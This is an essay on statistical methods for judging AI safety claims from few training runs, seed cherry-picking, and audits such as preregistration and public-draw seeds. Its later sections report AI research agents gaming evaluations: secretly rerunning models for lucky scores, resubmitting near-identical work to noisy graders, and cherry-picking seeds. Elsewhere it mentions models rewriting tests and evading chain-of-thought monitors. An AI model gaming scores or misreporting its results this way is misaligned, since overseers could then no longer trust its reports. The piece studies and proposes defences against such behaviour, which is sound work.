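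OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that it more often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Neither finding shows that the model is misaligned, but both abilities would make it easier for a misaligned model to pass. A score from GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same score from GPT-6 Astra, though the results don't support thezvi's stronger claim that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

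The press accounts describe one rejected model and one released model but give no count of any other candidates OpenAI trained or tested. If GPT-6.2 Astra was the first attempt after GPT-6.1, its results deserve more trust than if OpenAI tried several candidates and it was the first to pass.

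## Stating what a few runs show about a training method

A developer can test a released model on any number of prompts, and each one adds evidence about that model. These tests add much less evidence about the training method, because all the answers come from one training run.

### "This method is safe"

Suppose a recipe produces a failing model with probability $p$ on each run. "Failing" might mean that the model complies with more than 1% of harmful requests, as long as the developer fixes the definition before testing. If the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all pass is $(1-p)^n$. A developer who has seen $n$ clean runs can rule out any $p$ so high that this would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

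$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The last column of the table gives the corresponding limit when one of the runs fails.

| Runs | Highest plausible failure rate, no failures | Highest plausible failure rate, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

If none of $n$ runs fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is about ten or more. Three runs without a failure are compatible with a recipe that fails more than half the time.

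The limit is an upper bound rather than a best guess. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after $n$ clean runs would be $1/(n+2)$, which is 20% after three runs and 8% after ten. A developer may have good reason to expect a lower rate because similar recipes have rarely failed, but that evidence comes from the other recipes rather than these runs, so the write-up should include it.

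The same formula works for prompts. If a model answers 299 prompts without a failure, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is at most 1%, again at 95% confidence. "No failures in 3,000 tests" might mean that three models each answered 1,000 prompts. Each model's failure rate is then at most 0.3% per prompt, but the training method could still produce a bad model up to 63% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model agents, reports one run with seed 0 for each of its original main results, and rightly does not count segments resumed from a saved checkpoint as extra runs. Ten post-trainings of one base model count as ten runs for a claim about post-training that model. For a claim about the whole recipe, they count as only one run if the base model determines whether the result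 is safe, and the limit is then 95% rather than 26%.

The other assumption is that the test always detects the failure. If it catches only a share $d$ of failing models, the limit on the failure rate becomes $p_{\max}/d$. If it catches half, the limit from 59 clean runs rises from 5% to 10%, and three clean runs give no limit.

For a kind of failure the developer does not know about, $d$ may be close to zero. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) illustrates this with reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. The models could hack in more than one way, but the hypothetical developer could detect only one of them. The developer picked the model with the highest score, defined as reward minus twice the rate of detectable hacking. Among models not trained with the paper's own method, the one picked hacked in 28% of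 its attempts, counting both detectable and undetectable hacks.

A model can also pass a safety test because it lacks the ability to misbehave. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested a way of preventing reward hacking in a small simulated environment and found no hacking in some runs. Those runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The paper warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. A run without hacking is therefore evidence of safety only if the model also learned the task, so the report should give the model's task score next to its safety result.

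### "This can happen"

One run is enough to show that a recipe can produce a certain behaviour, provided that the behaviour persists on new prompts. Readers still need to know how many runs the researchers tried. If a property has a 5% chance of appearing in each run, it will appear at least once in 20 runs with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

If a team trains 20 models and describes only the one with a given property, it truthfully shows that the training method can produce that property. But readers will probably assume that this happens much more often than once in 20 runs.

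The number of runs changes what a single case implies about frequency. If a team trained one model and it showed the behaviour, the 95% interval for the rate is 2.5% to 100%. For one case in 20 runs, the interval is 0.1% to 25%, and for one in 100 it is 0.03% to 5.4%. One case in a single run should worry anyone who plans to use the recipe, while one in 100 matters mainly if many people will use it or a single failure would be very harmful.

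The calculation also applies to false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, testing 20 harmless models has a 64% chance of flagging at least one, so a flagged model needs a second test on new data.

Researchers who search through prompts should also report how many they tried. Betley and colleagues studied emergent misalignment using eight questions that they had picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those eight questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Either set is enough to show that the behaviour exists, but the 48 questions are a better guide to how often it occurs.

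Schreiber and Goldstein then tested how common the effect is. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and seven with neither. (The paper's text gives six for the last group, but its table lists seven, which brings the total to 12.) They conclude that only two of the 12 models show the effect consistently.

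Two seeds are few for such a conclusion. If a model shows no effect in two runs, the effect could still occur in as many as 78% of runs, and if it shows the effect in both, the rate could be as low as 22%. The three models with a significant result in only one seed may not be inconsistent either. In each, the other seed also shifted towards misalignment, so a real but modest effect might have reached significance in only one of the two runs. The paper still reports its results well, because readers can see the number of seeds and the outcome for each model with a significant result.

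### Choosing a model organism

A researcher who wants a model organism has a good reason to pick the seed. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* explains why such models are useful, crediting the idea to Hubinger and colleagues (2023). Misalignment that arises by itself is hard to study because researchers often don't know whether a given model is misaligned, and the model may differ in many other ways from those it is compared with. When researchers create the misalignment deliberately, they know what a detector should find and what a treatment should remove.

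Model organisms can also be used to estimate $d$ in the formula for clean runs. If a test catches 20 out of 20 independent organisms, it probably catches at least 86% of models like them. This estimate is useful only to the extent that real failures resemble the organisms.

For these purposes, researchers can fairly discard the runs that did not develop the fault, just as a medical researcher testing a treatment leaves out healthy patients. They should not then use the remaining runs to estimate how often the recipe causes the fault. An estimate of $d$ should include the weaker cases, not only the clearest one, because a detector that finds the fault in the most extreme of ten organisms may miss it in a typical one.

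The number of discarded runs can show how often a training method fails. The consistency-training study set out to create five kinds of organism in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. One kind was meant to acquire a preference through subliminal learning. The researchers trained 25 models of this kind, using five seeds for each of five base models, and fewer than 20% measurably picked up the preference. They dropped this kind and reported why. If they had published only the successes, of which there were at most four, each would have been a genuine case, but readers would not have known that the method failed in more than 80% of runs.

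For the four kinds they kept, the researchers gave the rule for excluding organisms but did not say how many they excluded. Their figure of 108 organisms is what the full plan would produce: four kinds, each with five seeds for five smaller models and one seed for two large ones. Either no organism failed or 108 is the number before exclusions. The plan also implies 500 treated models from the five methods in which the smaller models generate their own training labels, but the paper reports 482. Readers cannot tell whether the missing 18 are due to organisms without the fault or to later problems. The paper could have made this clear by giving the number of organisms trained and the number kept for each kind.

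A common worry is that a researcher who searches hard enough can make any model look bad. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* raises this worry about searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. The essay argues that people will take strong action only on evidence of bad behaviour that they can understand, and that researchers looking for such behaviour must visibly avoid optimising too hard for it.

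The worry applies less strongly to seeds than to inputs. A seed search can only find what the training recipe already produces by chance. A researcher who tries 1,000 seeds has a 63% chance of finding at least one model with a property that occurs in one run in 1,000, and that model really does have the property. A search for inputs can go further, because a long enough prompt can practically instruct the model to misbehave, and the result may then reflect the prompt more than the model.

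Stating the size of the search answers part of the objection. A stronger answer is to run the same search on a control, such as a model trained the same way on harmless data. If 200 seeds or prompts produce as many alarming cases in the control, the search itself explains the result. In the work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues used models fine-tuned on secure code as a control. They saw the broad misbehaviour only after training on insecure code, so their choice of questions is unlikely to explain it.

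### "This intervention reduces the problem"

Researchers often want to test a treatment on a model that clearly has the problem, so they start with the worst one available. This can make a useless treatment appear to work. The worst score in a group is usually partly due to bad luck, and that luck does not repeat when researchers measure again. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

Suppose ten models give harmful answers to 30% of requests on average. Their true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and a test of about 130 requests adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ points. By the best-of-$n$ formula, the worst of ten scores is about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. On average, only 9/25 of that excess comes from real differences between the models, and the rest is test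 noise.

| Measurement | Expected rate of harmful answers | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of ten models, first test | 37.7% | – |
| The same model after a useless treatment | 32.8% | 4.9 points |
| A new model trained with a useless change to the recipe | 30.0% | 7.7 points |

The apparent improvement is larger in the last row because a new run also removes the chosen model's real disadvantage. This effect can be large. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Someone who used the worst of those models as a baseline, changed something irrelevant and fine-tuned again could report an improvement of up to 0.09.

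Testing the chosen model a second time before treating it removes the 4.9 points, because the second test gives a fair starting value. Retesting does not help when the treatment requires a new run, so researchers then have to compare several new runs with the treatment against several without it. If the treatment continues training an existing model, they also need an untreated or neutrally trained copy for comparison, since further training of any kind may change the behaviour.

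Consistency training covers several methods that train a model to give similar answers to related prompts. The consistency-training study measured changes only in organisms that had shown the fault in the first test, so regression to the mean could explain some of the improvement. Emergent misalignment decreased in 72% of 160 treated models, and the paper reports $p < 10^{-7}$. But those models came from at most 27 organisms, most of which went through several methods. If an organism's first score was too high by chance, every method applied to it would appear to help. The 160 results are therefore far from independent, and the true $p$-value must be larger.

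The study also had a control, in which model organisms trained on their own most probable answers without any attempt to make them consistent. Emergent misalignment fell by an average of 0.8 points in the control, by 5.3 when models trained on their own revised drafts, and by 17.2 when training made their internal activity similar for related prompts. Regression to the mean would have lowered misalignment in the control in the same way, so its effect was probably small, unless training on their own answers made the models worse and hid it. Regression also cannot explain why sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, usually increased after consistency training, because regression would have reduced it.

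Selecting a checkpoint can create a similar illusion. Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping fine-tuning early to avoid emergent misalignment. For each of the seven combinations of model and seed that ended up significantly misaligned, they looked for the last checkpoint without a significant effect. The evidence is convincing for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights. With one seed, its gap from the secure-code copy stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then rose to about 3 points on a ten-point scale.

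For the base version of the same model, the last "safe" checkpoint was step 36, just before the end of training at step 40. The effect at step 40 was significant only at the 5% level, and one such result among 24 comparisons could easily arise by chance. Since the effect was barely significant at step 40 and just short of significance at step 36, the difference is little evidence about whether stopping helped. The researchers could check by choosing the stopping point from these runs and then applying it to new seeds.

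In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion weights to solve programming problems. The model could cheat, for instance by rewriting the tests its code had to pass. To discourage this, they added a monitor that checked the model's internal activity for signs of cheating and lowered the reward when it found them. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%.

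A share of solutions does not show how many runs went well. To find that out without picking a starting model, researchers can train several new runs with the treatment and several without it. Suppose a team did this for a similar penalty and got these results:

| Outcome (invented example) | Ten runs without the penalty | Ten runs with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 7 | 2 |
| Training collapsed | 2 | 1 |
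| Solved problems honestly | 1 | 7 |

These counts would support the claim that the penalty makes honest models more common. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives $p = 0.02$ for the difference between one honest run and seven. For cheating, seven runs against two gives $p = 0.07$, so even ten runs per group leave some doubt. The claim that the penalty *prevents* cheating would be false, because two models trained with it still cheated. The interval for the cheating rate with the penalty is 2.5% to 56%.

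The collapsed runs belong in the table because a treatment could also reduce cheating by stopping models from learning anything. If the team had trained only one model in each group, then at these rates there would have been a 49% chance that the untreated model cheated and the treated one was honest. The team could then have reported that the treatment eliminated cheating.

### When there is only one large run

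Most developers of large models cannot repeat all of training even three times. They can repeat part of it, or repeat all of it on a smaller model, but either way they learn about only some of the variation between runs.

The most direct option is to repeat post-training from the same base model. This shows whether a safety result depends on the post-training seed, but it doesn't measure how much the result depends on the pretraining run. For jailbreaks, Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variance and the post-training seed for 19%. With those shares, a developer who repeated only post-training would see about 37% (19/51) of the variance between runs, and so would underestimate the standard deviation by about 40%.

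More post-trainings of the same base model would not fix this. One model's jailbreak rate typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.4 points. If the same shares apply to that gap, averaging over any number of post-trainings of one base model would reduce the error to about 2.7 points at best, while averaging over three base models with one post-training each would reduce it to 2.0. Repeated post-training is still the right experiment for a developer who will build every release on the same base model, because they only need a claim about that base model.

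A developer can also save a checkpoint late in pretraining and continue training from it several times, with the remaining data in a different order each time. Lu and colleagues used this design to compare different kinds of final text. Their six branches required 52 billion tokens of pretraining in total, compared with 297 billion for six separate runs.

Branches share all training before the checkpoint, so comparing them misses any variation that arises there. This is a serious gap because, in the small networks Kwok and colleagues studied, tiny changes mattered most at the very start of training. The difference Lu and colleagues found when they branched after 49 billion tokens almost disappeared when they branched after 4 trillion. Late branches may behave alike because they had too little training left to diverge. The spread between branches is best read as a rough minimum for the spread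 between full runs.

Repeating the whole recipe on a small model includes the early part of pretraining, but it cannot show behaviour that appears only in large models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, the only open models that became misaligned with both seeds had 235 billion and 671 billion weights. A developer might train an 8-billion-weight version 20 times, see no misalignment and calculate an upper limit of 14% on the misalignment rate. That limit could be badly wrong for the large model, even though it would be correct for the small one.

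Model size matters more for some behaviours than for others. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, even the small ones all became misaligned, although the effect was stronger in larger models. The direction of an effect may also change with size. In the consistency-training study, the training seemed to increase reward hacking in 70-billion-weight models, although it had mostly reduced it in smaller ones. The study used only one seed per large model, so this result is a reason for caution but is too weak to count as a finding.

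Small models may be more useful for estimating how the variance divides between stages. If small-scale runs give a pretraining variance $P$ and a post-training variance $F$, and repeated post-training of the large model gives a standard deviation $s_F$, the developer can estimate the standard deviation between full runs of the large recipe as

$$s_F\sqrt{1 + \frac{P}{F}}$$

Using Chang and colleagues' shares of 32 for pretraining and 19 for post-training, a standard deviation of 2 points between post-trainings implies about 3.3 points between full runs. This estimate assumes the ratio is the same in large models, which the developer cannot check without repeating the large run. It is still better than an estimate of 2 points, which assumes pretraining adds no variation.

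None of these substitutes is equivalent to repeating the large run, so the claim has to say which training steps the developer repeated. If five post-trainings of one base model all passed, a fair statement would be: "We post-trained this base model five times. Each model complied with fewer than 1% of our test requests. At 95% confidence, up to 45% of new post-trainings of this base model could exceed that level. We did not repeat pretraining, so we have no estimate for models built on a new base."

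## Showing that a seed was not secretly chosen

The statement "we post-trained this base model five times and every model passed" is only useful if there were no other runs. If a recipe fails half the time, a developer can collect five passing models from about ten runs, and a write-up that omits the failures looks just like an honest one. The sections below describe several safeguards that can make the statement more credible, starting with the weakest, which also takes the least work.

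### Reporting every run

A developer can publish a table with one row per run, including the runs that crashed or scored badly. Readers can then calculate the average, the spread, and how much picking the best run inflates the result. Readers can't tell from the table whether it is complete. But a developer who leaves a run out of a table headed "all runs" is making a false statement, and some people who would omit the run count from a paper would not do that.

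If the software records each seed before training begins, a log is better than a table typed up at the end, because the developer would have to delete an entry to hide a failed run. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), which looks for selective reporting by AI systems that do research on their own, requires those systems to keep a version-controlled log of every trial. Deletions from such a log normally leave a trace.

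*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) also recommends disclosing the computing budget. The paper is about explanations of automated decisions, but the advice works for training too. If a paper reports one pretraining run of 745 hours and a total budget of 7,450 hours, a reader can ask how the remaining hours were used. This check is much weaker for post-training. In Chang and colleagues' study, an extra post-training run would have used only 4% as much computing as a single pretraining run.

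### Fixing the seeds and the predictions in advance

A developer who announces "we will use seeds 1 to 5" before training can't later swap seed 3 for seed 6. Hinns and colleagues recommend such seed lists, or fixed procedures that average over several seeds, wherever chance affects a result. However, the developer could still have tried seeds 1 to 5 in private before announcing them.

The list of seeds also does little good unless the training recipe is fixed. Training is so sensitive that almost any trivial change to the recipe has the same effect as picking a new seed. A developer who dislikes the results can change the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00101 and get new results from the same five seeds.

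*Preregistration* closes this gap by putting the whole plan in a dated public document before the results exist. For a safety claim, the document might say: "We will post-train this base model with seeds 1 to 5. We predict that at least four models will comply with fewer than 1% of the attached requests. We will count a crashed run as a failure." The developer can't later raise the threshold to 2%, switch to an easier test or declare the worst run invalid.

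Preregistration proves that the plan existed on a certain date, but the developer could have already run the experiment before that date, or registered ten plans and published only the successful one. A public register that lists every plan under the developer's name helps with the second problem.

### Letting a public draw choose the seeds

The developer can also give up the choice of seed altogether. The choice matters for more than inflated scores. Theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), cited in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), shows that someone who chooses the randomness in training can hide unwanted behaviour in a model.

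Choi and colleagues wanted to let an auditor check what data a model was trained on, and part of their solution is a rule for producing the seed. It uses a cryptographic hash function $H$, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The seed for a dataset with examples $d_1$ to $d_a$ is

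$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big),$$

where $\circ$ means joining the pieces end to end. The seed fixes both the initial weights and the data order. The developer therefore can't pick convenient starting weights, or arrange the data to steer training towards a model that already exists.

However, the developer chooses $s_{\text{rand}}$, a 32-bit number that Choi and colleagues included to allow several experiments on the same data. The rule makes it hard to lie about the data, but a developer can still train with 20 values of $s_{\text{rand}}$ and declare the best one. Removing the number would not help much, because changing one character of one training example also gives a new seed.

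To prevent this, the number has to come from somewhere the developer can't control, and it has to appear after the recipe is final. Suppose a developer wants to show that five post-training runs are a fair sample:

1. On 1 March, the developer puts the data, code, settings, test plan and number of runs into one file. The developer publishes the file's hash, $C$, and keeps the file private.
2. The same announcement names a public source of random numbers, such as the national lottery draw on 8 March.
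3. On 8 March, the lottery produces its numbers, which form $R$.
4. Anyone can now calculate the five seeds as $s_i = H(C \circ R \circ i)$, for $i$ from 1 to 5.
5. The developer trains with these seeds and reports all five runs.
6. An auditor later receives the file, hashes it and compares the result with $C$. The auditor then recalculates the seeds and checks that the training records start from them.

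The developer could not have tried these seeds before 8 March because $R$ did not exist. If the developer changed the recipe after that date, its hash would no longer match $C$. For a new pretraining run, the auditor can also generate the initial weights from the seed and compare them with the first saved weights, since Chang and colleagues found that a seed reproduces the initial weights exactly. In post-training, the initial weights come from the base model, so the auditor has to use the data order to check the seed.

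Publishing a hash takes almost no effort, so a developer could publish 20 hashes for 20 slightly different recipes, run them all, and later reveal only the file for the recipe that did best. Readers therefore need to see every hash the developer has published for the project, and should treat any hash whose file the developer never reveals as a missing result. The developer might also run the five seeds correctly, dislike the outcome and publish no results.

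### Handing over the training records

The public draw establishes which seeds the developer should have used. An auditor needs the training records to check that the released model came from those seeds. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, these records are the training data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints.

The obvious check is to repeat the whole run, but this takes as much compute as the original. A rerun with the same seed also usually ends with different weights, so a mismatch at the end of training is not evidence of cheating.

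Choi and colleagues instead use a method from earlier work that repeats short segments. The auditor starts from checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the data the developer claims to have used next, and gets weights $\hat{W}_i$. These should be close to the developer's own checkpoint $W_i$, relative to how far the weights moved:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\big)} < \varepsilon$$

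The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for hardware noise. Each segment begins from the developer's checkpoint, so the differences don't build up over the whole run.

Repeating even short segments takes a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues add a test that needs no training. A model does slightly better on examples it has just trained on than on comparable new ones, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the model did train on the reported data between two checkpoints, its advantage on that data should jump at the second checkpoint. In experiments with a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, the jump was visible with only 1% of the data. They estimate that their new tests add 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any segments the auditor repeats.

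Choi and colleagues tested a trick that a developer might use to hide a chosen seed. The developer trains one run from the declared seed and another from a lucky one, then hands over the early checkpoints of the first and the late checkpoints of the second. When they joined two GPT-2 runs this way, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data used just before it. Filling the gap with averages of the two sets of weights hid the jump, but these artificial checkpoints failed the memorization test.

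The scheme has gaps that matter for safety claims. It can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or a small direct edit to the weights. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which makes up much of a modern model's post-training, because the seed depends on data that don't exist until the model produces them. Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and do not claim that they are provably secure.

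### What the checks cannot rule out

Even a perfect check of the records confirms only the declared run. The developer may have trained and discarded 30 others, and the declared run's records would not show it.

Hinns and colleagues make this argument about counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision about them. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. If being male would also have got her the loan, the lender has an obvious reason to withhold that explanation. An auditor with all the code can confirm that the stated procedure produces the explanation the applicant received, but cannot rule out that the lender looked at others.

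They also tested whether picking could be detected from the quality of the explanations. They compared 100 pairs of runs with matching seeds, in which one run could change any feature and the other avoided sensitive ones such as sex. Explanations are normally better if they change fewer features, and restricting which features can change might be expected to make them worse. But the restricted run did better in 25 of the pairs, so chance variation between seeds was large enough to hide the picking. In another example, an audit of ten cases found nothing wrong, while an audit of 100 found eight cases that revealed the picking. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss it 43% of the time.

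The point about discarded alternatives applies to training runs as well as explanations, and so does the statistical problem. Suppose an auditor suspects that a published model is the best of $n$ runs, and knows exactly how the recipe's scores are distributed. If the auditor raises an alarm only for scores in the top 5%, an honest single run will cause a false alarm 5% of the time, and the best of $n$ runs will cause an alarm with probability $1 - 0.95^n$. No other test based on that one score can catch the selection more often at the same rate of false alarms.

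In practice, the auditor doesn't know the distribution and has to train new models. With 19 new runs, the matching rule is to raise an alarm if the published model beats them all. This happens one time in 20 if the seed was not selected, and with probability $n/(n+19)$ if the published model is the best of $n$ runs.

| Runs the developer secretly tried | Chance of detection, distribution known | Chance of detection with 19 new runs |
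|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 23% | 21% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% |
| 20 | 64% | 51% |
| 100 | 99% | 84% |

A test to catch someone who picked the best of ten seeds would need nearly twice as many runs as the picking did, and would miss the selection about two times in three. Hinns and colleagues prefer setting rules in advance to detecting selection afterwards, and that preference is well founded here too.

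A developer bound to one seed by a public draw can still train with it ten times, get ten different models and keep the best. Any of the ten would pass the checks on its records. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, a GPU library's unseeded randomness alone produced about 85% of the full spread in accuracy, so rerunning one seed would give the developer most of the benefit of trying different seeds. Training that is reproducible bit for bit, which OPEN-1B was built to allow, would close this loophole.

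### AI agents that pick seeds

AI agents now run many experiments themselves and can try seeds far faster than people can. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, argues that an agent that tries many seeds and presents the one that clears a threshold is p-hacking, whether or not it represents its actions that way. The survey adds that typical systems keep no record of the comparisons they discard.

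Anthropic documented a clear case in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning known methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

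One of the tricks the researchers had not predicted was "iteratively cherry-picking random seeds". In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the cycle. This may be worse than picking once, because the new models may inherit answers that happen to suit this particular test, and the next round of picking adds more luck.

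Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring had turned their test set into a validation set. The study doesn't show how much of the 0.97 came from picking. Some of the agents' progress was real, since their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that they had not used to develop it. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. A third gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system.

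In a second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner looked for cheating more systematically. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. A monitor then read the transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and found cheating attempts of some kind in 39 of 1,601 (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent had run the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its problem.

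The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this was most of it, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. It warns that future models might not reveal them.

Arcadia Impact, which runs small teams of Claude agents on alignment research, saw the same behaviour dominate a whole project. The agents were supposed to gather evidence for a blog post, which AI judges scored. They worked out that the scores were noisy and began resubmitting nearly the same text in the hope of a lucky score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. In another project, an agent decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical configurations in a row.

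Not every agent behaves like this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which researchers checked all the agents' code and raw model calls and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, although seven of 11 people had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. The agents tended to start with attractive claims and drop them when the results were negative. Two projects are too few to establish a rate, but leaderboards may explain some of the difference. Rerunning a model, which is good practice when researchers average the results, becomes cheating when a leaderboard keeps only the highest score. Averaging all submissions of the same method would remove the incentive.

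### Why limits on submissions help little

Wen and colleagues report that limiting how often agents could ask for a score suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks.

Under the best-of-$n$ formula, cutting submissions from 100 to ten leaves 61% of the inflation from picking the best result but removes 90% of the feedback that honest researchers get.

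A hidden confirmation set works better because the agents get no score from it. They can still pick lucky seeds, but the luck doesn't carry over to the final measurement. Hiding only the test questions isn't enough. Arcadia Impact's agents couldn't see the questions, but they could see their scores on a leaderboard, and that let them exploit the noise.

Chen and colleagues had their agents try to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without knowing that another one existed. From the leading methods, the researchers chose the one that scored best on the hidden benchmark, so that benchmark became a selection set. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool that holds open-ended conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, and made no selection based on those results. The model trained with this method did better than the untrained model on almost every problem.

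They also had each agent describe its method in a short paper that it could not edit after seeing the result. This prevents an agent from inventing a rationale afterwards but doesn't stop it from rerunning the same method, which was the most common form of cheating.

The confirmation set should come from a different source than the data the agents work with. Wen and colleagues found that some methods exploited accidental patterns in the mathematics and coding data and still did well on harder test questions of the same kind. They recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

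### Replaying an agent

Unlike human researchers, agents can be reset and run again. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, use this to measure how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. They first gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant one 54% to 98% of the time.

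To correct for this, the researchers reset the agent and give it many subsamples of the data. They then compare how often it chooses its original analysis overall with how often it does so on subsamples where that analysis gives a $p$-value at least as low as the original. The ratio is

$$\lambda = \frac{P(\text{chooses the analysis} \mid \text{favourable subsample})}{P(\text{chooses the analysis})}$$

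By Bayes' rule, the chance of seeing such a low $p$-value, given that the agent chose this analysis, is $\lambda p$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the agent's choice did not depend on the result and $p$ needs no correction. In one application, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. With $\lambda$ at 2.42, a reported $p$ of 0.03 would become 0.07. In simulations, the method reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%.

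The method assumes that the agent's prompt didn't depend on the data. It suits data analysis, where a replay is quick. For an agent that picks training seeds, each replay would require new training runs, so keeping a complete log would take much less compute.

Reading the agent's final report is not enough to rule out a secretly chosen seed. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas reached different, often opposing conclusions from the same data, yet 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of human experts and 86% passed an AI review. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated alignment research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. An agent that keeps lucky safety scores could contribute to this.

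### A reader's checklist

Readers usually have only the paper. Each of these signs is a reason to ask questions, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it matters | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The paper gives no number of runs | The score could be an average, a single run or the best of many | The author trained once and forgot to say so |
| The author's best score appears beside other methods' averages | The best of five equal runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean | Earlier papers published only averages |
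| The seeds are odd numbers such as 88, 2041 and 7310 | A list without a pattern leaves more room for choice than 1, 2, 3 | They are software defaults or copied from elsewhere, as 3407 may be from Picard's title |
| Each method has different seeds | The author could have chosen good seeds for one method and bad ones for the other | The experiments were separate, and unpaired comparisons don't need shared seeds |
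| A seed disappears between experiments | The missing run may have done badly | Larger models were too expensive to repeat |
| The runs agree unusually well | The best three of ten typically span 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 1.69 for three random runs | The recipe is stable |
| The computing budget covers far more runs than the paper reports | The others may be discarded seeds | The author spent the time on debugging or tuning |
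| The author excluded "failed" runs without giving a rule or a count | Bad results may have counted as failures | The runs crashed before producing a model |

The quickest follow-up is to ask the author for the number of runs and all their scores. A reader with some computing time can also train three models with new seeds. If all three score below the published model, that is only mild evidence that the seed was chosen for its score, because it would happen one time in four with an honest single run and about three times in four if the published model was the best of ten.
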